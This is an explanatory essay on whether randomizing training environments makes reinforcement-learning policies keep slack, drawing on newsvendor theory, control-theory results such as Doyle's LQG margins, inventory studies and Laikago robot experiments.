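# Does Varying the Training Environment Make AI Optimizers Keep Slack?

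## What counts as slack, and what does it mean to vary the training environment?

Reinforcement learning trains software to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The software acts, receives a numerical score, and shifts toward the actions that scored well. Engineers use it to steer robots, help run power grids, and decide how much stock a warehouse should order. Slack is anything in such a system that normal operation doesn't need but that absorbs shocks, such as spare stock, an idle generator, extra time in a schedule, or extra distance between vehicles. An optimizer has no incentive to keep slack unless its training at some point penalized the lack of it, and varying the training conditions is one way to introduce that penalty.

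For example, a program might order stock for a shop. Each week it reads the stock level and the open orders and picks a quantity to order. It learns in a simulator, a computer model of the shop, in which customers buy 100 units every week and the supplier always delivers in full and on time. Each unit sold earns money and each unit in storage costs money. Early in training, the program sometimes orders too much. The extra units never prevent a lost sale, because no delivery fails, but they add to storage costs every week. Training therefore reduces the orders until no spare stock is left. Keeping no spare stock is right in the simulator, but it causes trouble when the program moves to a shop whose supplier can go on strike.

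The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the program chooses its next action from what it observes. The reward is the score for each step. An episode is one run through the task, such as a simulated year of weekly orders. The simulator is the model that determines the result of each action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward per episode, usually discounting later rewards slightly.

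Real ordering systems have the same structure. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues, 2023) describes one that Amazon researchers built for a large online retailer. Its weekly reward is the selling price times the units sold, minus the purchase cost times the units delivered. The formula has no storage charge, but discounting also makes it costly to hold stock. If next week's money counts for γ times this week's, with γ a little below 1, then buying a unit at cost c a week earlier than necessary costs (1 − γ)c. The formula doesn't reward having stock on hand, so spare units are worth buying only if the simulator contains weeks in which they prevent a lost sale.

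The team trained one policy in a simulator where every order arrives whole after a random delay, and another where vendors ship only part of an order or split it over several weeks. They then tested both on a year of historical data with the messier deliveries. The first earned about 110% of the reward of a standard ordering rule, and the second earned about 118% and placed larger orders. In live trials against the retailer's existing system, the first policy held 15.2% less stock than that system, while the second held 11.1% more in one trial and 3.3% more in another. The comparison is loose because these were separate trials, and for the last one the team deliberately chose a policy they expected to hold about as much stock as the existing system. Still, the direction fits the shop example. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and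 colleagues, 2025) also fits it, finding that learned policies reproduce many known properties of the mathematically optimal ones, so a policy that carries no spare stock may simply have learned its simulator well.

### Reserve, hedge and loose coupling

A reserve is a measurable quantity beyond expected need, such as safety stock or unused capacity on a power line. For the shop, it is the stock on hand minus the demand expected before the next delivery, measured in ordinary weeks before anything fails. Expected need has to include expected shortfalls. If a vendor ships 75 of every 100 units ordered, a shop that needs 100 units has to order about 133, and the larger order creates no reserve. This may explain part of the larger orders that Andaz and colleagues saw. Their live trials also show that order size is a poor measure of stock. One policy ordered 31.1% more than the existing system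 but held 15.2% less stock, while another ordered 7.2% less and held 11.1% more.

A hedge is an action that gives up some performance in the most likely case to lose less in others. If the shop buys a fifth of its goods from a second supplier at $12 a unit instead of $10, it pays an average of 40 cents more per unit in ordinary weeks. When the main supplier fails, it still receives a fifth of its goods, without having to hold extra stock. The natural measure of hedging is regret, the gap between what a policy earned in an environment and what the best policy for that environment would have earned. A hedging policy has some regret in the most likely environment and less regret than other policies elsewhere. Both need to be checked, because a badly trained policy also has regret in ordinary conditions, but without the lower regret elsewhere.

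Coupling is the degree to which a failure or change in one part forces changes in others. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In a loosely coupled system, according to the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, work can wait, steps can change order, and there is more than one way to reach the goal. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of air traffic control, where controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it endangers anyone. One can measure coupling by disabling one part and recording how many others fail or have to change course, and how soon.

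*Accidents, Normal* observes that the most economical operation and the highest throughput may require tight coupling, so rewarding an optimizer for economical, fast output favors tight coupling. It also notes that loosely coupled systems tend to have buffers and substitutes by luck, while in tightly coupled systems somebody must design them in. We would expect an optimizer to remove slack that exists by luck first, since no term in the reward protects it. Dulac and colleagues are more optimistic than Perrow, who thought accidents inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. They argue that simpler, decoupled designs can usually reach the same basic goals. They also warn against treating every extra part as slack. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

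### How training environments vary

A training distribution is the set of environments and shocks a policy is trained on, and how often each occurs. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty tasks, sorts disturbances by where they enter. They can corrupt what the policy observes (a wrong stock count), alter the action it takes (an order that goes through for the wrong amount) or change the environment itself (a supplier that closes). It also matters who picks the variation and how often it changes, and the main families of method differ on both.

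In domain randomization, the designer sets a range for each of several simulator parameters, and the computer draws values at random from those ranges. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target while varying 95 parameters, including the mass of each arm segment (from a quarter to four times the default) and the friction of the puck. Most parameters kept their values for a whole episode, but sensor noise and the delay between actions changed at every step. On the real robot, a policy trained without randomization failed all 10 trials, while a policy trained with randomization and a memory of past steps succeeded in 89% of 28 trials. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues report that drawing new values once per episode is the most common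 practice, though nobody has justified it rigorously.

That timing matters for slack because a policy can learn that a supplier is slow all year and plan around it, but has reason to hold extra stock if the supplier may fail in any given week. *Delayed Heuristic-Behavior-Target Coupling for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning in Inventory Control* (2026) combines the two in an inventory benchmark. One version has uninterrupted supply, and the other adds disruptions with a level of risk that stays fixed through each run and is hidden from the learner.

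In adversarial training, an opponent picks the disturbances or environments that hurt the policy most. In a 2017 design by Pinto and colleagues, which Muratore and colleagues describe, a second learning program pushes on fixed points of a simulated robot's body while the policy tries to do its task. The two train in turns, and one's gain is the other's loss. The opponent can respond at every step, and it changes as the policy improves. Designers have to limit the opponent's strength, because otherwise it can create situations in which no policy could succeed, and then the policy learns nothing.

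Population-based training raises many policies or opponents together, with copying, selection or matching among them. Each policy's environment includes the others, so it varies with their current behavior and shifts as they learn or as selection replaces them. The designer chooses the rules of matching and selection but does not specify the resulting situations. A population can also provide alternatives to fall back on. Muratore and colleagues describe a six-legged robot that Cully and colleagues built in 2015, with a large set of walking policies learned in advance. When damage slows the robot, it tries members of the set until one works. Muratore and colleagues classify this as domain randomization, so the borders between the families are not sharp. The spare gaits are a kind of slack because they existed before the leg broke, although each one alone might keep no margin.

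### Surviving a shock, reacting to it, being ready for it

Muratore and colleagues call the term robustness "overloaded with different meanings", including quick reaction to a disturbance and tolerance of errors in the model. Here, robustness means only that the score survives a shock. Adaptation means that the policy detects the change and quickly alters its actions, while slack means that a margin existed before the shock. Robustness is therefore an outcome, and adaptation and slack are ways of achieving it.

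Three shops could lose their supplier for two weeks and still end the year with the same profit. The first has two weeks of spare stock, which it paid to store. The second has none but switches to an expensive express supplier on the first day. The third has none and does nothing, but the stoppage falls in a quiet fortnight. A test that measures only profit would score all three the same. If a port closure then stopped both suppliers in a busy month, only the first shop would get through, and no one could have predicted this from the earlier scores.

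Telling a reserve apart from adaptation takes other measurements. The simplest is to record the stock on the day before the shock. A tester can also rerun the shock with the policy's orders frozen at their usual level, which removes adaptation, or with the stock cut to expected need just beforehand, which removes the reserve. The drop in score in each rerun shows how much the score depended on what was removed.

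Few robotics experiments go this far. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) draws a related distinction between robust policies, which may give up performance in many environments to avoid failing in a few, and adaptive ones, which adjust to the environment they find. But its results are success rates, as are those of Peng and colleagues, where a randomized policy without memory succeeded on the real robot in 67% of 12 trials, against 89% for the version with memory. The gap suggests that adaptation helped, though its size is uncertain with so few trials. We can't tell from a success rate whether the arm also pushed more cautiously than it needed to.

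Inventory studies more often report the stock itself. In *Two-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Operations*, Cho, Stoll and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated used-car business in which one policy restocks, another sets prices as customers arrive, and both keep learning during operation. Mean profit was 9.2% higher than with the best method that adapted only one of the two decisions when demand and supply shocks struck together, and 11.8% higher under a prolonged shock. They attribute the advantage mainly to the recovery period, when their system got higher prices, kept more stock and lost fewer sales. This is good evidence of adaptation but weak evidence of slack, because it concerns stock kept during recovery, not stock held before the shock.

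### Familiar, larger and unmodeled shocks

How a shock tests a policy depends on how the shock relates to the training distribution. Suppose the shop's simulator includes delivery delays of up to two weeks. A ten-day delay is inside the trained range, and a six-week delay is a larger shock of a trained kind. A fire in the shop's storeroom is an unmodeled shock, because the simulator has no setting for it.

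Performance already drops a lot from the first class to the second. Packer and colleagues ran six simulated control tasks with fixed settings, with settings drawn from a moderate range, and with settings outside that range. PPO, a standard training algorithm, succeeded 78% of the time when it trained and tested on the fixed settings, 71% when it did both on the moderate range, and 48% when the test settings differed from the training settings. That last number understates what varied training can do, because it averages three pairings, two of which trained on fixed settings only. For a one-legged hopping robot, the three success rates were 86%, 40% and 10%. These results are from 2018, but the weakness persists. In 2025, Gu and colleagues found that current methods, including ones built for robustness, often fell short on difficult tasks even when only one kind of disturbance was present.

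A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 is a real-world example of a known kind of shock occurring on a larger scale. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop and occasionally to request a confirmation check. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), this arrangement had been "effective during smaller outages". The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to the congestion. The cars could drive through dark signals, but the system lacked the spare capacity to answer so many requests at once. Coupling between the cars made the problem worse, as a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some stopped taxis were blocking others, which is hard to undo for a system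 that handles each car separately. Waymo does not say how much of this behavior came from training, so the case illustrates the kind of shock but does not test any training method.

New combinations of familiar conditions are hard to classify. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a policy that trains with low friction at normal gravity and with low gravity at normal friction, but never with both low at once. They call a test with both low "combinatorial interpolation", since the policy has trained on each value separately. For reserves, it is safer to count such a case as a larger shock, because a week of stock may be enough to survive either a late delivery or a surge in demand, but the two together may require two weeks of stock.

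Kirk and colleagues' categories all assume a named parameter, such as friction or gravity, and an unmodeled shock has none. But varied parameters and unmodeled shocks are not always easy to separate. Peng and colleagues taped a packet of chips under their puck, which lowered its friction, a parameter they had varied in training, but also changed the contact in ways their simulator did not represent. The arm still succeeded 91% of the time. A shock can also have a new cause but a familiar effect. Even if training included only strikes, two weeks of spare stock covers a strike, a flood or a bankruptcy equally well when the only effect is late delivery, but it doesn't help when the goods themselves are recalled for safety.

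## When does uncertainty make the best policy hold a reserve?

Varying demand makes an optimizer keep spare stock only under certain conditions. A shop that always faces the same demand has no use for spare stock, but more variability can enlarge the best reserve, shrink it, or leave the best policy unchanged, depending on the costs and on where the randomness enters. Economists and control engineers established this decades ago for optimizers that find the exact best policy. It limits what varied training can achieve, because if the best policy for a simulator holds no spare stock, longer training and larger networks only bring the learned policy closer to holding none.

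### Ordering stock before seeing demand

The simplest case is the newsvendor problem. A seller orders stock once, before knowing the day's demand, and cannot keep the leftovers. Let cᵤ be the cost of ordering one unit too few, usually the lost profit, and cₒ the cost of ordering one too many. F(Q) is the probability that demand is at most Q.

Suppose the seller has ordered Q units and considers one more. With probability 1 − F(Q) demand exceeds Q, so the extra unit sells and saves cᵤ. With probability F(Q) nobody buys it, and it costs cₒ. The extra unit is worth ordering as long as (1 − F(Q))cᵤ is greater than F(Q)cₒ. The seller should keep adding units until the two are equal, which gives

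F(Q*) = cᵤ / (cᵤ + cₒ).

The fraction on the right is the critical ratio. It depends only on the costs and sets the percentile of demand that the order should cover. The variability of demand determines how far that percentile lies from the mean. Teaching slides from Georgia Tech describe a seller who buys newspapers at 70 cents, sells them at $1, and gets 20 cents back for each unsold copy. The seller misses 30 cents of profit on each copy they are short and loses 50 cents on each unsold copy, so the critical ratio is 0.375. Another copy is worth buying only if the chance of selling it is at least 62.5%, so the seller should expect to sell out on most days.

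For normally distributed demand with a mean of 100, the best orders are:

| Cost of shortage to cost of surplus | Critical ratio | Best order, standard deviation 20 | Best order, standard deviation 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 0.9 | 126 | 151 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 to 9 | 0.1 | 74 | 49 |

When shortage costs nine times as much as surplus, doubling the standard deviation of demand raises the reserve from 26 units to 51. When surplus costs nine times as much as shortage, the shop plans to run short, and more variable demand increases the planned shortfall. When the two costs are equal, the shop orders 100 units however much demand varies.

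Gerchak and Mossman (1992), in *On the Effect of Demand Randomness on Inventories and Costs*, worked out this relationship in general by making demand more or less random without changing its mean. *Monopoly Pricing in Vertical Markets with Demand Uncertainty* (2017) writes such a change as κX + (1 − κ)μ, where X is the original demand, μ is its mean, and κ is the amount of randomness. Each percentile's distance from the mean is then proportional to κ, and so is the gap between the best order and the mean. More randomness therefore moves the best order further from the mean, in whichever direction the costs had already moved it.

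If demand is symmetric, a shop should order more than mean demand whenever shortage costs more than surplus, but skewed demand changes that threshold. The University of Athens' *Notes on the Newsvendor Model* work through a case with exponential demand, where small values are common and large ones rare. With a mean of 1 and shortage three times as costly as surplus, the best order is 1.39. Exponential demand falls below its mean 63% of the time, so a shop should order more than the mean only if shortage costs at least 1.7 times as much as surplus.

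When shocks are rare, a reserve is worth holding only if a missing unit costs far more than a spare one. Suppose demand is 100 units in 98% of weeks and 200 in the other 2%. An order of 100 covers demand in 98% of weeks, so it remains the best order unless a missing unit costs more than 49 times as much as a spare one. So even if a simulator includes a shock at its realistic frequency, the optimal policy may hold no reserve against it.

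Pooling independent demands doesn't always reduce the best stock either, even though it usually smooths demand. Gerchak and Mossman give one example, and the 100-or-200 shop is another. At a critical ratio of 0.97, two separate shops each order 100, for a total of 200. If they share a storeroom, at least one has a surge in about 4% of weeks, so 200 units cover only 96% of weeks and the best joint order rises to 300.

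The mean and variance of demand are thus a poor guide to the reserve. *How Larger Demand Variability May Lead to Lower Costs in the Newsvendor* (1998) shows that a larger variance can even go with lower costs for some distributions, though not for common ones such as the normal. *Moment Ambiguity and the Limits of Robust Stochastic Optimization* (2026) constructs two demand distributions with matching moments (summary statistics such as the mean and variance) whose best order quantities differ by an arbitrarily large factor. A designer who matches a simulator to the mean and variance of past sales could still train a policy to hold the wrong reserve.

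More cautious objectives don't guarantee a reserve either. In *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023), a shop knows only the mean and variance of demand and prepares for the worst distribution that fits them. It should order more than the mean only when its profit on a sold unit exceeds its loss on a surplus one. In the risk-averse version in *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem* (2025), the best order falls to zero when uncertainty is high.

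The newsvendor rule may also explain why messier deliveries raised stock in the Amazon experiments of Andaz and colleagues. In those experiments, a leftover unit that sells a week later costs only a week's discounting on its purchase price. Suppose a product costs $10 and sells for $15, and a dollar next week is worth 99.8 cents this week. A missing unit then costs $5 and a spare one costs 2 cents. The critical ratio is 0.996, and with a standard deviation of 20 the best order is about 153. When a missing unit costs this much more than a spare one, almost any added variability increases the reserve.

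### Noise that leaves the best response unchanged

Control engineers often use a different cost, which grows with the square of the error. Let x be a system's distance from its target, such as the error in a room's temperature, and let u be the controller's action. One step later the distance is

x′ = ax + bu + w,

where a is the share of the deviation that persists, b is the effect of each unit of action, and w is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The controller minimizes the average of x′² + ru², where r is the price of effort.

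Because w averages zero and doesn't depend on the action, the average of x′² is (ax + bu)² + σ². The noise adds the same σ² for every action, so the best action is u = −abx/(b² + r) with or without noise. This is an example of certainty equivalence, which lecture notes from Caltech describe as getting the same answer after replacing the noise with its average.

Stanford University's *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control* (2009) extends the argument to many steps. It works backward from the last step and shows that the expected future cost is always a quadratic function of the state plus a constant. The noise affects only the constant, so no change of policy can reduce the cost that the noise adds. In a simulated example with five state variables and two controls, the best policy had an expected cost of 224.2, compared with 137.6 for a controller that knew all the future noise in advance.

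In this setting, a reserve only adds error. Aiming m units away from the target raises the average squared error from σ² to m² + σ², and the extra m² doesn't depend on the size of the noise. Squared error penalizes high and low misses equally, which is similar to having a critical ratio of 0.5. In *Uncertainty and Simple Monetary Policy Rules* (1999), Hall, Salmon and colleagues trace the result to the economist Henri Theil in 1964, when economists were fairly confident that they could identify the right model and leave only additive noise.

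By contrast, uncertainty can make a reserve optimal when the cost jumps at a limit. Suppose a grid operator earns $1 for each unit of power scheduled on a line, up to its limit of 100, and loses $1,000 if the actual flow exceeds the limit. Without noise, the operator should schedule the full 100. If the flow varies normally around the schedule with a standard deviation of 5, the best schedule is about 85, and with a standard deviation of 10 it is about 73. The noise is still simply added to the schedule, so the shape of the cost alone creates this reserve. Similarly, a robot penalized for its squared distance from its path has little reason to stay clear of a ledge unless falling off carries a separate penalty.

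### When the effect of the action is uncertain

Certainty equivalence breaks down when the randomness multiplies the action. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, analyzed this case for economic policy. A central bank, for instance, may want to close a gap of size y* without knowing exactly how strongly its interest rate works. If each unit of action has an effect with mean b and standard deviation s, an action of size x leaves an average squared gap of

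(y* − bx)² + s²x².

The last term grows with the action, because a larger action has a less predictable total effect. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives the best action:

x* = by* / (b² + s²).

With b = 1 and s = 0.5, the best action is 80% of the full response y*/b. For a gap of 1, the full response leaves an average squared gap of 0.25, and the weaker response leaves 0.20. The weaker response is a hedge because it leaves a fifth of the gap open in the most likely case but makes smaller errors when the action turns out unusually strong.

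Such a hedge can work against holding a reserve. Suppose a shop needs 100 units and its vendor ships an average of 75% of each order, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Brainard's formula, which minimizes expected squared error, gives an order of 120 units, compared with 133 if the vendor always shipped exactly 75%. The shop then expects to receive only 90 units. It accepts this shortfall because a larger order would also make a large surplus more likely. If shortage cost much more than surplus, the same uncertainty could push the order above 133.

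The practical size of this effect is less clear. Hall and colleagues report two estimates for US interest rates. Estrella and Mishkin found that uncertainty about the model's coefficients reduced the best response to inflation by less than 5%, while Sack found that it roughly halved the initial response. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000) points out that the best response is strongest when the action's mean effect equals its standard deviation, so it doesn't steadily rise or fall with the action's power. With s at 0.5, the best action for a gap of 1 rises from 0.8 when b is 1 to 1 when b is 0.5, then falls back to 0.8 when b is 0.25. By then the action is so weak and unreliable that the chance of it backfiring outweighs the case for using more of it.

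Brainard's formula also requires a known standard deviation. Hall and colleagues cite the economists Thomas Sargent and James Stock, who doubt that policymakers can measure their uncertainty about the economy this way. The designer of a trained policy faces an equivalent problem when there is no basis for choosing a shock's size and frequency.

### When the system's own behavior is uncertain

Uncertainty about a, the share of a deviation that persists, instead calls for a stronger response. *Uncertainty and Optimal Policy Intensity in Fiscal and Incomes Policies* (Shupp, 1976) explains why. If a varies unpredictably from one period to the next, a larger deviation today makes the next period less predictable, because a multiplies the remaining deviation. Shrinking the deviation now reduces that uncertainty. This benefit exists only if a later period follows and effort is penalized, since without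 a penalty the controller would close the gap completely anyway.

A two-step calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose a averages 1, b = 1, and squared deviations and squared effort have equal weight. If a is certain, the best first action cancels 60% of the deviation. If a has a standard deviation of 0.5, the best first action cancels about 64%. Of the cases with a purely quadratic cost, this one comes closest to creating slack in advance, because the controller uses extra effort now to keep the system nearer its target before the next disturbance arrives.

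Shupp also simulated an economy with two policy instruments over twelve periods. Without uncertainty, the best initial use of the main instrument was 31.8, and additive noise did not change it. Uncertainty about the effects of both instruments lowered it to 26.9, while uncertainty about the economy's own coefficients raised it to about 35. When only the main instrument had an uncertain effect, its use fell to 23.1 and use of the other rose from 15.9 to 25.0. The direction of these effects can differ between models. In a model of wage and price controls, where the cost included the product of the deviation and the action, uncertainty about the action's effect could strengthen the response. Shupp advised simulating any particular system before drawing conclusions.

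Underestimating a can have severe consequences. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, give an example in which a deviation grows by 5% per step if left alone, but the designer estimates 1%. Effort is heavily penalized, so the controller that is optimal for the estimate cancels only 4.24% of the deviation at each step, and the deviation still grows by about 0.8% per step. The best controller for the true value would cancel about 10.6%. Because too weak a response can let the deviation grow without limit, while too strong a response only wastes some effort, a designer who considers a range of possible values should lean toward the stronger response. Here a is fixed but unknown, while in Shupp's model it changes every period, but both kinds of uncertainty favor more vigorous action.

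Central bankers have reached similar conclusions about inflation. Jefferson (2024), in *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*, a speech as vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, endorsed Brainard's caution in many circumstances but gave uncertainty about the persistence of inflation as a reason to act more strongly. For someone building a simulator, which parameters to randomize therefore matters as much as how widely to vary them. Randomizing a motor's strength makes the effect of an action uncertain, while randomizing how fast an unbalanced robot tips over makes the system's own behavior uncertain. These two kinds of uncertainty can push the best policy in opposite directions.

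### Optimal under noise, fragile to model error

A stability margin measures how wrong a model can be before a controller makes deviations grow instead of shrink. Let m be the true strength of the action divided by its modeled strength, so m = 1 when the model is right. The range of m over which the system stays stable is a form of slack, because normal operation never uses it.

If the controller observes the full state, the optimal policy has a generous margin even without any noise in the model. Take a continuous-time system whose deviation grows at rate a when left alone. An action of −kx, where k is the strength of the response, slows this growth by bk. Minimizing a quadratic cost gives

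bk = a + √(a² + b²q/r),

where q is the weight on deviations and r the weight on effort. The square root is larger than a, so the best controller pushes back more than twice as hard as it needs to in order to stop the growth. The action could lose half its strength, or become any amount stronger, and the system would remain stable. The same guarantee holds for systems with many state variables. Nobody asked for this margin, and no shock in training was necessary to produce it.

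The guarantee disappears when the controller works from partial, noisy measurements. The best policy then combines the same response as before with an estimator, which uses the model to reconstruct the hidden part of the state. Engineers call this the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, after its linear dynamics, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that these controllers have no guaranteed margin.

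Doyle's counterexample has two state variables, but the controller measures only one. Let m be the actual effect of an action divided by its modeled effect. For the system to remain stable, m must be less than 1 + 1/(df), where d measures how strongly the estimator reacts to new measurements and f how strongly the controller reacts to the estimate. More noise in the system raises d, and a heavier penalty on deviations raises f. As they grow, the limit approaches 1, so even though the controller is optimal for the noise in its model, the system becomes unstable if actions are slightly stronger than the model assumes. This happens because the estimator uses the modeled effect of past actions to predict the unmeasured variable. An error in that effect makes the estimate wrong, and a strong response amplifies the error.

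Reinforcement learning can also produce a policy with very little margin for error. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) searched for a policy on a version of Doyle's example by repeatedly improving randomly chosen starting policies. To save computation, they calculated the expected reward exactly instead of estimating it from simulated runs. For this version, the optimal controller becomes unstable if the action is 2% weaker or 0.07% stronger than modeled. The learned policy performed about 8% worse than the optimum and tolerated an action up to 3.7% weaker or 1.1% stronger. Its slightly larger margin came from imperfect optimization, and a better search would have removed it.

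Adding variability during training did not necessarily increase slack. In Doyle's example, more random disturbance from outside makes the margins smaller. So does a heavier penalty on deviations, which a designer might add in the hope of making the system safer. Margins grew when training randomized the link between action and effect, by multiplying the policy's action by a random factor drawn from a range of up to 40% either side of the normal strength. Widening the range increased the margins further but worsened performance in ordinary operation. A simplified model of a flexible aircraft gave the same pattern. The contrast between the two kinds of randomness is hard to dismiss, though both systems are small and the two researchers left the theoretical explanation to future work.

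### Acting before or after the shock

Whether a reserve is worthwhile also depends on how much the policy has to decide before the shock. A newsvendor needs a reserve only because they must order before they know demand. If they could see demand first and receive goods immediately, they would order exactly what customers wanted and keep no spare stock, however much demand varied.

Quadratic control problems let us measure the value of waiting. In the Stanford example, the policy that observed the state at every step had an expected cost of 224.2. A controller that fixed all 30 actions at the start had a cost of 423.7, hardly better than the 442.0 from doing nothing. The whole difference between the two controllers comes from reacting to events as they happen. The policy that observed the state does well under random shocks without holding any reserve.

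Most real policies can react to some extent, but reacting has drawbacks. Suppose a missing unit costs the shop $9, a spare one costs $1, and demand has a standard deviation of 20, so that the best order is 126. If an express supplier can deliver any missing units for $3 more than the usual price, a shortage of one unit costs $3 instead of $9. The critical ratio then falls to 0.75 and the best order to 113. If the express premium is $1, the best order is 100, which is the average demand, and the reserve is gone. At 50 cents the best order is 91, and the shop relies on the express supplier even for part of its average demand. The three lower orders are calculated for an express supplier that never fails. If the supplier in the simulator never fails either, an optimizer will cut the reserve by just as much, whether or not the real supplier is that reliable.

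## Does domain randomization make learned policies hedge?

Domain randomization should make a policy hedge whenever no single way of acting is best in every simulator it trains in. Robots trained this way often move more slowly or carefully, and engineers call their policies conservative. But few experiments check whether this caution gives a robot more margin for shocks, and in some cases it looks like plain underperformance.

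### Training for the average of many simulators

Let ξ be one complete set of simulator settings, such as floor friction and the weight of a load, p the distribution from which the computer draws it, and R(π, ξ) the expected total discounted reward that a policy π earns under those settings. The objective, as Tiboni, Klink and colleagues formalize it in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023), is the average over the draws:

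J(π) = E[R(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p.

Training repeats four steps:

1. The computer draws new settings ξ from p.
2. The current policy runs through an episode under those settings, while the computer records every observation, action and reward.
3. After many episodes with different draws, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely.
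4. The loop starts again with the new weights and fresh draws.

In the basic version, the policy doesn't receive ξ as an input. Suppose a walking robot trains on firm and slippery floors and has two gaits. The fast gait scores 10 on a firm floor and 0 on a slippery one, where the robot falls. The careful gait scores 8 on a firm floor and 7 on a slippery one. A policy that can't tell the floors apart has to use the same gait on both. If the floors come up equally often, the careful gait has the higher average, 7.5 against 5. Choosing it is a hedge because the robot gives up 2 points on firm floors to gain 7 on slippery ones. If fewer than 22% of the floors are slippery, the fast gait has the higher average and the policy no longer hedges.

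The best achievable reward in each simulator doesn't depend on which policy we train, so maximizing average reward is the same as minimizing average regret. The best policy hedges against a setting only according to how often it comes up and how much reward is at stake, unless the designer replaces the average with an objective that gives the worst draws more weight. Hedging can also mean acting more vigorously, as in Fujinami and colleagues' example, where the designer was unsure how fast a deviation grows. A policy with a memory of past steps can often infer how slippery the floor is from its first few slips, which reduces the need to compromise.

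### The Laikago experiments

Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, measured the speed and tolerances of policies for Unitree's four-legged robot Laikago. They rewarded each policy for following a rough sketch of a gait, and trained it on 1,600 simulated robots at once for up to 1,000 training rounds. Then they increased one disturbance at a time until the robot could no longer stay balanced for 10 seconds. The test checked only balance, so a robot could pass while ignoring the commanded speed.

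The policies trained without randomization had wide margins. When pacing, a gait in which the two legs on one side swing together, the simulated robot could carry an extra 20 kg, about twice the mass of its body. It also tolerated a delay of 17 milliseconds (ms) between sensing and acting. With the same kind of policy, the real robot carried an extra 8 kg and tolerated a delay of 16 ms, while its own delay is usually under 4 ms. As with the quadratic controllers that observe the full state, these margins appeared even though no shock in training required them. The random noise that the training algorithm adds to actions to try out alternatives may have helped.

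This was surprising because earlier work on the same robot model had needed randomization and further adaptation on the real machine. Xie and colleagues copied two of that work's design choices. They trained pacing policies that received no information about the body's velocity, and trotting policies (diagonal legs swing together) with joints four times as stiff as in their own policies. They trained each with and without randomization of mass (within 20% of the default), inertia (within 50%), motor gain (how strongly a motor pulls a joint toward its commanded angle) and delay (0 to 20 ms). They left sideways pushes and slopes out of training to see whether tolerance would carry over to them.

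| Policy | Extra mass tolerated (kg) | Delay tolerated (ms) | Sideways push tolerated (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing, original design | 20 | 17 | 43 |
| Pacing, no velocity, not randomized | 18 | 12 | 22 |
| Pacing, no velocity, randomized | 9 | 38 | 13 |
| Trotting, original design | 9 | 17 | 50 |
| Trotting, stiff joints, not randomized | 18 | 17 | 18 |
| Trotting, stiff joints, randomized | 8 | 41 | 12 |

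In pacing without velocity feedback, randomization raised the tolerated delay from 12 to 38 ms, almost twice the longest delay in training. But it halved the tolerated mass, even though mass was also randomized, cut the tolerated push from 22 to 13 newtons, and reduced tolerance for weak motors. A likely reason is that a policy whose commands may arrive late has to correct gently, since a sharp correction at the wrong moment makes things worse, and gentle corrections do little against a push.

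Randomizing everything also slowed the original trotting design, reducing its top speed from 1.1 to 0.9 meters per second (m/s) both in simulation and on the real robot. Randomizing only the delay, up to 20 ms, increased the delay it could tolerate from 17 to 32 ms, and this result also held on the real robot. Xie and colleagues concluded that engineers should randomize only the parameters that cause trouble.

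The averages in the table come from three policies per setting, all for one model of robot, and the results behind some averages vary a lot. The stiff trotting policies tolerated 18 kg without randomization, with a standard deviation of 12, so the apparent fall to 8 kg with randomization could be chance. Only the gain in tolerated delay far exceeds the spread in both gaits. Other design choices mattered more than randomization. Removing velocity feedback cut the tolerated push in pacing from 43 to 22 newtons, and stiff joints cut it in trotting from 50 to 18. All the policies with altered designs, randomized or not, failed on the real robot. Even adding sideways pushes to training didn't make up for the missing velocity feedback.

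### Is a slower robot a safer one?

The extra tolerance for delay is slack, because ordinary operation uses less than 4 ms of it and the rest is there before anything goes wrong. It is less clear whether the robot traded speed for slack. Xie and colleagues measured the drop from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s on the original trotting design, but they measured how full randomization affects tolerances only on the altered designs. They give no top speed for the policy with randomized delay alone. No policy in the study has both a measured loss of speed and a measured gain in tolerance, so the slower trot could be a hedge or simply worse performance.

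A speed-matched test would separate the two. The tester would run the unrandomized policy at 0.9 m/s too, then load both robots until they fall. If both fall at the same load, the lower top speed gave no margin for weight beyond what an operator could get by slowing the faster robot down.

To look for a reserve, the tester would also record the robot's state just before each shock: how much motor torque is unused, how low the body is, and how close the feet are to slipping. The tester could raise a crouching robot to normal height just before the push and see how much tolerance it loses. Freezing the policy's reactions, as one can with a shop's orders, wouldn't work because a walking robot falls over without feedback.

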